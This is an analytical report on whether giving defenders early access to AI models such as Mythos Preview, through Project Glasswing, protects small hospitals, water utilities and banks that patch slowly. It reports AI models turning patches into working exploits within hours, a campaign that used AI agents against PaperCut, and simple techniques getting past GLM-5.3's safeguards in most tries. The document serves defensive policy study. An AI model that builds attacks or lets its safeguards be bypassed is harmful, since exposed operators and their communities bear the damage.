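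The "time to exploit" is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Google's threat researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives the same figure for 2025.

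The average can be negative because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. If attackers start using four flaws 50 days before, 8 days before, 10 days after and 20 days after their respective patches come out, the average is −7 days. An operator who installed every patch within a week would still have patched two of the four flaws before attacks on them began.

The average also leaves out every flaw that attackers never used, which is nearly all of them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the 176,384 flaws added to the main international register between January 2024 and October 2026 with two catalogs of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Among flaws that had been public for long enough to tell, attackers had used about 0.9% within two months of publication and 1.0% within three. These shares include zero-days.

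That is about 1,300 flaws in 32 months, or roughly 40 a month across all registered products. Attackers concentrate on widely used software, so before April 2026 they used 1.8% of flaws within two months of publication for a group of large American firms that includes Microsoft, Apple and Cisco. If a small hospital's products have 500 newly published flaws, attackers might use five to nine of them within two months. Even two IT staff could probably patch nine flaws quickly, but on the day of publication they can't tell which ones attackers will use.

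The catalogs record when an attack became publicly known, so the 1% figure leaves out quiet break-ins like the one in Littleton until somebody discovers them. The long gaps that Edwards found before KEV listings suggest that attackers also start using some flaws much later, so a flaw that nobody has used after three months isn't safe to leave open. And if AI leads software makers to publish far more flaws, the percentage will fall even if attackers use just as many as before.

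For a small operator, the date of the first attack may matter less than the date when attacks become common. Attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public, according to earlier research that Mosk cites. In 2025, at least two groups of attackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, before a patch existed, and three more groups used it after patches came out in late July. A water utility that patched promptly would have been protected only from the three later groups.

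Mandiant draws the report's figures from its own investigations of targeted attacks, and its clients are probably larger than most small operators. According to SecurityWeek, the three flaws attackers used most often to get in were in SharePoint and in business software from SAP and Oracle. A town water department is unlikely to own the SAP or Oracle products. The −7 days figure therefore reflects how fast the best attackers are and is a poor estimate of when an attack would reach a small town.

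### From patch to working attack

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning that into a working attack used to take rare skills and a lot of time. Anthropic cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

In 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model recent patches for the Firefox browser and the core of Windows. The flaws had become public after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have read about them. The model built working attacks for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches and 8 of the 21 Windows patches, although Microsoft doesn't publish Windows' source code. The slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

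Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organization's centrally managed devices, according to Anthropic's figures in SecurityWeek. All eight Windows attacks would have been ready before then. However, these attacks only give more control to someone who already has access to the computer.

Attackers no longer need a restricted model for this kind of work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model built attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

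The low price is a little misleading, because Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test setup. They spent about as much on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched.

With Firefox, an attacker could start work before users had any patch to install. The same happens when a flawed component sits inside other makers' products. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that after a fix came out for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption component, owners of industrial control systems and firewalls had to wait weeks for their own patches. Some never got one because the maker had gone out of business.

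Faster attacks make the biggest difference to operators who patch quickly. Suppose an organization patches half of its remaining vulnerable office computers every 14 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack, 23% of the computers are still unpatched when it is ready. If they need two days, 91% are. For equipment that takes 334 days to halve, SecurityScorecard's figure, the unpatched share rises only from 94% to over 99%. Slow patchers were already exposed when attacks took a month to build, so AI has reduced their protection only slightly at this step.

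Besides building the attack, an attacker has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, all of which take time and money, as Anthropic points out. Murphy and Stone expect AI to speed up the search for targets too. That search is already easy for some equipment, since Forescout used a public search engine to find thousands of exposed controllers.

### From a restricted model to one that anyone can run

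Holding back a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until they can get an equally good one elsewhere. That model will most likely be open-weight, so its developer can't withdraw it after release or stop a particular person from using it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and found the Chinese models four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

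AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also warned that the results can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually big advance.

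Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete attacks without help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

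Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent estimates of open-weight models' lag are only slightly longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The security company Irregular found that closed models are still clearly better at continuing a long attack after setbacks, so open-weight models may catch up sooner at building an attack than at carrying one out.

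Closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag between closed and open-weight models stays the same, open-weight models will be able to break into such a network by about mid-2027.

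However long the window is, it can therefore give defenders an advantage for perhaps four to seven months, and some attackers may not have to wait that long. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a well-funded group might steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, and that a window gives defenders a head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers obtain a substitute. The four to seven months start when the restricted model first exists, not when selected defenders begin using it, so a developer that takes two months to choose its partners has used up a good part of the advantage.

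### Why attackers passed over weak targets

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They argue that most of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce, and that AI will end this scarcity.

The argument starts from the work an attack required before AI, when a person had to choose the target, build or adapt the attack, and find a way through an unfamiliar network. Few people could do this, many of them could earn a good living legally, and police sometimes caught those who turned to crime. There were far more weak targets than attackers had time for.

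An organization could therefore neglect security, usually without consequences. After a year without an attack, managers had no reason to raise the security budget. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Suppose an attack takes $3,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time, and a small utility has a 5% chance of paying a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is $1,000, so the criminal looks for a richer target. If an AI model cuts the cost to $300, attacking the utility and hundreds of others like it becomes profitable, even though their security is no worse than before.

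Murphy and Stone expect the cost of an attack to fall because models can run much of it unsupervised and guide people who lack the skills. They also expect AI to remove some of the clues investigators use to identify attackers, which would make crime less risky.

AISI's simulated network gives a rough idea of the saving. A run with GLM-5.2 costs an estimated $46, compared with 20 hours of an expert's time, although GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through. Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from July 2026, averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access.

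The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This is unrealistic for a large bank with a security team on duty all night, but much less so for a hospital whose two IT staff may both be off duty overnight.

Defenders can use AI too. Murphy and Stone accept that it will help software makers write fixes, and that customers will benefit once those fixes arrive. But they think the main delay is in installing fixes, not writing them. They see more promise in tools that list every device and program on a network. In 2017, staff at the credit agency Equifax patched a serious flaw within days of its announcement but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application two months later and went unnoticed for 76 days. An automatic list might have caught the omission, but each organization has to fit such a tool to its own network, and a small operator may not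 have the staff to do it.

Another objection is that a small organization may be right to do nothing if an attack would cost it less than better security. Murphy and Stone reply that an organization's own costs are a poor guide because much of the harm falls on other people. This applies strongly to water utilities and to hospitals, whose outages harm patients and neighbouring emergency departments.

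### What attacks in 2026 show about small targets

Being small gave water systems little protection in the July 2026 attacks, which reached towns as small as Braham. Credit unions, many of them small, also reported hundreds of cyber incidents in the year to April.

These cases fit Murphy and Stone's prediction that obscurity would stop protecting small organizations, but they don't show that AI was the reason. The July attackers needed only exposed controllers, and if Iran was behind the attacks, a government that wants to disrupt towns doesn't need to profit from attacking each one. The 2023 attack on Ongoing Operations showed that small organizations weren't completely safe earlier. A single year's total for credit unions can't show a trend.

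There was also little public evidence of serious attacks using the new open-weight models in their first weeks. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, thinks nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is only weakly reassuring, because victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used a model, and the hackers in Littleton went unnoticed for longer than GLM-5.3 had been out.

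Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, offers the simpler explanation that criminals do no more work than they have to, and flaws that are years old still get them into plenty of systems, so they don't need to ask a model for new ones. Sanabria had seen good evidence of attackers using AI for deceptive emails, fake websites and parts of some attacks, but little sign that they commonly used it to create zero-days.

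Attackers often don't need a software flaw, as the attacks on Unitronics water controllers showed. But among the larger organizations that Mandiant investigates, flaws were still the most common way in during 2025, ahead of deceptive phone calls. The three most used flaws all have identifiers from 2025, so they were not years old. Old flaws and weak passwords probably account for a larger share of attacks on small operators than on Mandiant's clients, but no dataset here separates small victims from large ones.

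If Sanabria is right, finding new flaws early will help small operators less than getting them to install old patches and change passwords. Murphy and Stone's argument could still hold, because it doesn't depend on new flaws. A model that can, with little effort, try a three-year-old flaw on every small utility in the country would be enough to support it. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes able to run a whole attack.

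By late October, so many critical flaws had become public that people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the firms that respond to attacks were under strain. Murphy and Stone had warned that organizations that put off security work until after an attack would all need the same few specialists at once. A small hospital would be competing for them with customers who can pay far more.

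## How much protection a head start gives a slow patcher

A developer that holds back a new model can give defenders a head start of perhaps four to seven months. How much an operator patches in that time depends mainly on three numbers, and a short formula gives a first estimate.

### Coverage on release day

Let W be the length of the pre-release window, v the time the software maker needs to find a flaw and ship a patch, and h the operator's half-life, all in days. The patch comes out on day v, which leaves W − v days to install it before the public gets the model. Half of the affected systems still lack the patch after one half-life, and a quarter after two. Coverage on release day, the share of systems with the patch installed, is therefore

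coverage = 1 − 2^(−(W − v)/h)

when W is longer than v, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the window lasts 30 days and the software maker ships the patch on day 10. Utilities then have 20 days to install it before release. That is only 7% of their 270-day half-life in SecurityScorecard's data, so 95% of their systems are still unpatched on release day.

The table uses v = 10 throughout.

| Half-life | Where the half-life comes from | 30-day window | 84-day window | 168-day window |
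|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Hypothetical fast operator | 63% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 36 days | Organizations scanned from inside | 32% | 76% | 95% |
| 270 days | Utilities, scanned from outside | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 334 days | Organizations with 11 to 100 employees, scanned from outside | 4% | 14% | 28% |
| 426 days | Finance, scanned from outside | 3% | 11% | 23% |

The 36-day figure, from Cyentia's *Remediation Snapshot*, is typical across industries, but the figure for manufacturers is 69 days. Manufacturers are slower largely because they have fewer Windows computers, and a water utility's controllers don't run Windows either.

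If a utility has a single pump controller, there is about a 5% chance that the controller has the patch when the public gets the model. Lengthening the window by a week would add less than two percentage points. Even a window of 168 days, or five and a half months, leaves two thirds of the utilities' systems unpatched.

### A longer window or faster patching

In the formula, halving the half-life has the same effect as doubling the number of days between the patch and the release. If utilities cut their half-life from 270 days to 14, coverage after a 30-day window would rise from 5% to 63%. To reach 63% with a half-life of 270 days, they would need about 386 days between the patch and the release, which would require a window of about 396 days, or 13 months.

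Anthropic may once have thought a 13-month head start was possible. According to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026), the company expected similar capabilities to spread within six to 18 months. But GLM-5.3 came out four to five months after Mythos Preview. By day 396, attackers would have had an open-weight model with comparable skill at building attacks for about eight months.

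A half-life of 14 days is realistic for office computers that update themselves, judging by Qualys's data. Nothing in the scanning studies suggests that small operators patch firewalls or controllers nearly that quickly.

An older model also supports installing patches faster. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) combined published data on how quickly software makers write patches, systems receive them and attackers build working attacks. They assumed that half of all systems get a patch within about 100 days. In their model, the share of systems that attackers could exploit peaked 55 days after a flaw became public, at 41%, and was still 8.5% after a year.

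In Lohn and Jackson's calculation, removing the delay in writing patches barely changed the curve. Installing patches five times as fast lowered it much more, and helped even if attackers could build an attack instantly. The calculation covers only the flaws that become public before a patch exists, about 22% of the total. But patch writing should matter most for those flaws, so installation is probably at least as important for the rest.

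### How far to trust the estimates

The formula assumes that operators install the same fraction of their remaining patches every day. For organizations with 11 to 100 employees, this fits SecurityScorecard's data well at first. These organizations took 136 days to fix a quarter of their flaws, and a constant rate with a half-life of 334 days predicts 139. They sped up after the halfway point, fixing three quarters of their flaws in 549 days instead of the predicted 668.

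The study gives no figure for the first few weeks, and a 30-day window covers only those weeks. If some systems update automatically, coverage could pass 5% within days. A utility that patches only during a yearly shutdown goes from no coverage to full coverage at that shutdown.

The half-lives also come from very different datasets. Part of the gap between 32% and 5% arises because some scans covered office computers from inside a network and others covered equipment over the internet. Comparing windows of different lengths is more reliable because the half-life stays the same.

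Having many more patches to install could lengthen half-lives for operators whose staff can fix only so many flaws a month. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models such an organization and assumes that its staff also get worse at picking out the dangerous flaws as reports pile up. If an IT firm installs the same number of patches every month, in no particular order, while its backlog grows by 60%, the half-life also grows by 60%. A half-life of 270 days, for example, would become 432 days, and coverage after a 168-day window would drop from 33% to 22%.

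Ten days is an optimistic value for v. According to Mosk's data, before the first companies in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview, they typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw sent to them by an outside bug-reporting program, and they fixed 28% of such flaws within 90 days. At that speed, a 30-day window would close before the patch came out, and a 168-day window would give utilities 14% coverage.

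Some evidence suggests that v has since become shorter. Software makers reserve an official identifier for a flaw before they publish the flaw, and the median time between the two steps fell from 75 days to 22 once these companies had access. The true v could be longer, though, because they may reserve the identifier only when the patch is nearly ready. If v is 22 days, a 30-day window gives utilities 2% coverage.

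The last assumption is that the software maker starts work on every flaw on day one. In practice it would keep finding new flaws throughout the window. If it finds them at an even pace and takes ten days to patch each one, a third of the patches miss a 30-day window. Average coverage for utilities then falls from 5% to 1.7% for a 30-day window, and from 33% to 17% for a 168-day window.

### Fewer days of exposure after the release

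A head start also helps operators that install the patch after the model's release, if it leads them to install it sooner. Suppose the model is released on day 30. Without a head start, the software maker gets the model that day and ships the patch on day 40. A 30-day head start lets it ship the patch on day 10.

If systems are patched at a constant rate with a half-life of 270 days, a patch is installed on average 390 days after it comes out. Without the window, attackers can use the flaw on such a system for about 400 days after the public release, because the patch takes ten days to come out and another 390 to be installed. The window cuts this to 370 days, or by 7%. For a system with a half-life of 36 days, it cuts exposure from 62 days to 35, or by 43%.

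The slow operator saves 30 days and the fast one 27, but the slow operator has so many exposed days that the saving makes little difference. If attacks are equally likely on every day after the release, the window prevents about 7% of them. If they all come on release day, it prevents 5%, the coverage on that day.

Attacks could also become more frequent the longer a flaw stays open, as more attackers learn to use it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a flaw that draws in new attackers in proportion to the number already using it. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and clear their queue of patches. For an operator with a half-life of 270 days, the number of attackers must therefore take more than 270 days to double.

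The expected number of attacks can be infinite in this model because the number of attackers grows forever. In another version, attackers gradually lose interest and the expected number is always finite. In both versions, long patching delays give attackers time to multiply, so the last systems to be patched can account for a large share of the attacks.

Cosandal and colleagues also gave attackers and defenders the same proportional boost from AI. In their example, patching kept up but the discovery of flaws did not, and the expected number of attacks went from finite to infinite. Equal access to a better model may therefore leave defenders worse off. A game-theoretic study examines this possibility in more detail.

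### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of an AI model as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can release its new model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker gets it. During those weeks, the attacker has to use the previous model.

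The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weeks over one or more flaws. Each week, each of them can try one step on one flaw:

- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
- The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can instead work back from the patch to an attack. After that, the attacker can use the attack every week.

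Every step before shipping has a certain chance of success each week, which depends on the AI model. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results while playing five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The average estimates for two of the five models they covered were:

| Step | Chance of success per week with Claude Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
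|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an attack without a patch | 14% | 26% |
| Build an attack from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes a little over three weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to build a working attack, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch because patching takes more steps. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, building the attack takes nearly 12 weeks on average, so the patch comes first on average.

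After the defender ships the patch, a fixed share of all systems, called ρ, gets it each week. Landolt and colleagues set ρ to 0.11, so that every system has the patch after nine weeks, based on a mean repair time of 63 days in the software sector. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of systems still unpatched. The lab wants to limit the defender's losses, but it also takes a loss for every week it keeps the model from the public.

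When both sides have the same model, better models don't help the defender much. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 a week, and the defender's losses barely fall, from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is the damage from one attack when no system has the patch. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.5 and attacks to 0.26 a week.

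Landolt and colleagues randomly varied GPT-5.1's estimates 150 times for each of four successive model releases to see how much the results depended on them. Giving the defender early access was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of these variations. For the release of Mythos Preview, the best early-access period was typically 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two.

The 80% to 95% is less certain than it sounds, because one language model played all five experts and the draws reflect only how much its answers differed between roles. The window lengths also depend on the penalty for delay, with a higher penalty giving a shorter window. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this penalty and chose a value that would make some window worthwhile, but not an endless one. They say the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

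### Slow patchers in the game

Small hospitals, utilities and banks affect the game only through ρ, which is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on AI. The game therefore can't show what would happen if an operator used an AI model to install patches faster.

Nine weeks to full coverage is also very fast. If the number of patched systems grows evenly over 63 days, the average system gets its patch after about 32 days. To match the 63-day mean they started from, Landolt and colleagues would have needed to spread the installations over 126 days and set ρ to about 0.056. Such means usually leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, so a realistic ρ is probably lower still. If half of all systems had the patch after 270 days, ρ would be about 0.013, less than an eighth of the value they used.

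A simplified version of the game, in which each step takes its average time and the attacker builds the attack without help from the patch, gives an estimate of this effect. With full coverage after nine weeks, early access would reduce the damage from 7.6 to 3.1 (59%), in the same units as before. With a half-life of 270 days, the damage would fall from 31.6 to 27.0 (15%).

Early access prevents about the same amount of damage for slow and fast patchers, but slow patchers suffer so much more damage that most of theirs remains. This matches the estimate from half-lives, in which slow and fast operators saved a similar number of days. The damage calculation assumes a window of at least 12 weeks, so that the attacker doesn't get the new model before finishing the attack.

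Landolt and colleagues leave defenders who patch at different speeds to future work, so their figures of 84 and 168 days are not recommendations for slow patchers. Murphy and Stone more broadly criticize research on whether AI favours attack or defence for generally assuming that defenders take the risk seriously and can invest soon enough to meet it. They think neither is true of many organizations with old software and few security staff.

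### How an early patch can hurt a late installer

The estimated 30-day benefit for a slow operator assumes that nobody attacks before the model is released. But once the software maker ships a patch on day 10, attackers can use the models they already have to work out the flaw from the patch.

Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against newly published flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printing. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and later compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

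Some owners of vulnerable devices can't install a fix until the manufacturer supplies it. Linux developers publish their fixes, and phone makers then have to add them to their own versions of Android. *Aftershock* (2026) describes working attacks on Android for 17 Linux flaws. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, and anyone could read them during that time. A hospital waiting for a device maker to adopt a fixed component is in the same position.

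Suppose a water utility patches its controllers only during a yearly shutdown, and attackers need ten days to turn a patch into an attack. A 30-day head start moves the patch's release from day 40 to day 10, so attackers are ready on day 20 instead of day 50. If the shutdown is on day 200, the utility is exposed for 180 days instead of 150.

A utility gains a lot if its shutdown falls between day 10 and day 40, because the window lets it install the patch that year instead of the next. The chance of this is 30 in 365, or about one in 12. The other utilities end up slightly worse off, and averaged over all possible shutdown dates, the gains and losses cancel out. So in this example, if attackers learn about the flaw only from the patch, the window gives utilities no benefit on average.

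In *The Oracle's Gambit*, too, attackers rely most on patches when coverage grows slowly. The share of attacks built from a patch peaks at 21% with one flaw and 54% with two. With two flaws, the defender may ship a patch for one while the attacker is working on the other, and the attacker can use that patch to build the next attack faster. The share falls to almost nothing if ρ is above about 0.45, which means every system has the patch within two to three weeks.

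However, making the attacker better at working out attacks from patches hardly changed the outcome of the game, because an attacker who couldn't use the patch would build an attack without it almost as quickly. The game may understate the danger, since its defender, unlike a real software maker, can see how far the attacker has got and delay a patch that would reveal too much.

### Would attackers find the flaw anyway?

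Defenders of early patching reply that an unpublished flaw is still dangerous, because attackers can use the new model to find it once the model is public. If the attackers in the water utility example get the model on day 30 and have a working attack by day 35, then without a window the utility is exposed before any patch exists. In that case, the window reduces average exposure by about 15 days. It still leaves the utility with its shutdown on day 200 worse off, but by 15 days instead of 30.

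It is uncertain how often attackers would find the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, cheap models the source files of programs in which an AI system had already found 95 flaws. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Three of the models, with 12 attempts between them, found 70 at a total cost of $66.

That search was much easier than a real one. The models were told which files to examine, at most seven for each flaw, while an attacker would have to search the whole program. They also did much worse on programs written in C, a common language for operating systems and network equipment, where the median model rediscovered 14 of 45 flaws. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, the company whose system first found the flaws.

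The flaws that Mythos Preview finds may be harder for weaker models to rediscover. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested weaker models on six of these flaws, again telling each model which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that attackers without the new model would miss many of the flaws that defenders find during a head start.

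The reply is therefore stronger for the period after the release than for the window before it. After the release, attackers have the same model that found the flaw, so holding back the patch would protect nobody for long. During the window, a patch may reveal a flaw that attackers couldn't have found yet. A slow patcher is then exposed for some extra weeks, but only if attackers use that particular flaw. They use about one published flaw in a hundred, and Mosk found no sign that they exploited the additional flaws that software makers published after Project Glasswing began.

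Popular products probably benefit most from early patches, because attackers with a new model will search them first. The case for early patches is weakest for an obscure pump controller that attackers might not have examined for years and whose owners install patches once a year.

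## What early access did for software makers

A head start can help only if software makers use it to find and fix flaws. The best evidence so far of how they use it comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the project on April 7, 2026, with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

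Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. Once the credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text or code) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. None of this money pays for installing patches at a customer's site.

On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group covered power, water and healthcare, and that many members were suppliers whose code other organizations depend on. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion was clearly not aimed at utilities that serve 1,500 people. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader program of vetted access for security professionals.

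### Did any of it reach small operators?

Anthropic didn't publish the names of the 150, but there is no public sign of a small hospital, water utility or community bank among them. The members that have come forward are bigger, such as the large regional bank in PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also invited states and other government agencies to a separate cyber defence group, with $100,000 in credits, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). It capped the group at 100 members, so even if every place went to a water utility, the group would include only one in 500 of the country's community water systems.

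Giving early access to the suppliers of small institutions matters more than giving it to the institutions themselves. The case is clearest for hospitals. About 40% of US hospitals use electronic health record systems made by Epic, according to IB Madison's *Customer demand drives Epic's new products*. Epic confirmed in August that it was a member of the early access group, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM*. Some small hospitals get Epic's system through an intermediary such as OCHIN, whose network includes rural hospitals like Madison Regional in South Dakota (OCHIN, 2025). A later OCHIN announcement refers to 2,100 rural and community care sites (OCHIN, 2025).

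Oracle sells smaller hospitals a records system called CommunityWorks (Oracle, 2024). Oracle wasn't a launch partner, but the number of flaws it published rose from about 28 per month before the launch to over 700 per month between June and September, according to Mosk's data. These counts cover all of Oracle's products, so it's unclear how many of the flaws were in small hospitals' records systems.

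For community banks, the suppliers to look for are the three core providers, Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS. Together they served more than 70% of banks surveyed in 2022, and Fiserv alone served 42%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. None of them was a launch partner, though any of them could be among the unnamed members. *ICE execs detail AI cybersecurity efforts through Project Glasswing* (Wolak, 2026) reports that another supplier, ICE, uses Mythos to look for flaws in its mortgage technology. This may benefit banks that offer mortgages.

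Water utilities have the weakest link to the project. Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security products, has joined, but it doesn't make the controllers that run the pumps. If it finds a flaw in one, the manufacturer still has to write the patch, and no controller manufacturer was a launch partner.

### How many more flaws the partners published

To study the project, Mosk used 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 are in the main international register, and the other 720 appear only in a Chinese database.

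The partners published far more flaws after they got the model, but some of the increase might have happened anyway, because other AI tools were improving too. Mosk therefore compared 13 companies with early access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, and the Chinese models they could use instead were months behind.

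The comparison uses proportional changes between the six months before the launch and the six months after. For example, if the partners' monthly count had gone from 100 to 240 while the Chinese companies' count went from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. Mosk's actual estimate is an increase of about 120%, or 36 more flaws a month for a company that used to publish 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. When Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

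The number of flaws published within three months of getting an identifier rose sharply, while the number that had waited longer didn't change, so the additional flaws weren't old reports that the companies had held back. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm increased about as much as memory errors, which AI models are especially good at finding because a crash confirms the error.

### How much of the increase came from Mythos?

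The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The increase was only about 40% when partners were compared with 26 large companies outside China that weren't partners at the launch. But that comparison stops in May, because some of those companies may have received the model in June. The gap between partners and Chinese companies was also modest at that stage, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, measured from February. So the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons.

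Another difficulty is that the partners could also use Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model that Anthropic made generally available in February. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the increase linked to Mythos fell from 120% to about 63%. The lower figure may be too low, because the partners were already using Mythos in March, before its official launch, and Mosk counted March as part of the Opus period.

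The strongest evidence that Mythos itself helped is that the flaws found by the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32. But this accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths if one counts flaws that the companies published without crediting anybody. Reports from outside researchers, who didn't have Mythos, roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have been using public AI models, in which case part of the measured effect has little to do with early access.

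Experienced outside researchers reacted differently. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than they otherwise would have, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This could help operators whose equipment comes from companies without early access. But based on the previous reporting rate of the roughly 980 researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code, the shift would add only around 30 reports a month, spread over thousands of other suppliers.

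### Fixing kept up, at least for published flaws

The partners were no slower at fixing flaws after they got Mythos, even though they had many more to fix. Mosk tested this using data from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from outside researchers and records when it reported each one and when the maker shipped a fix. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

Mosk also looked at the organizations that package Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most servers. They had to deliver many of the same fixes to their users without having the model. Their median time from the publication of a flaw to a fix stayed at one day.

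These results cover only flaws that have become public. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, according to the first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated May 22. Mosk's estimate implies that the 13 companies published about 470 more flaws a month than they would have without the model. At that rate, 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months to publish. The comparison is rough because there were about 50 partners at that point, and a company that fixes a flaw in its own online service may never publish it. Still, it suggests a large backlog of flaws that have been found but not made public.

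### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

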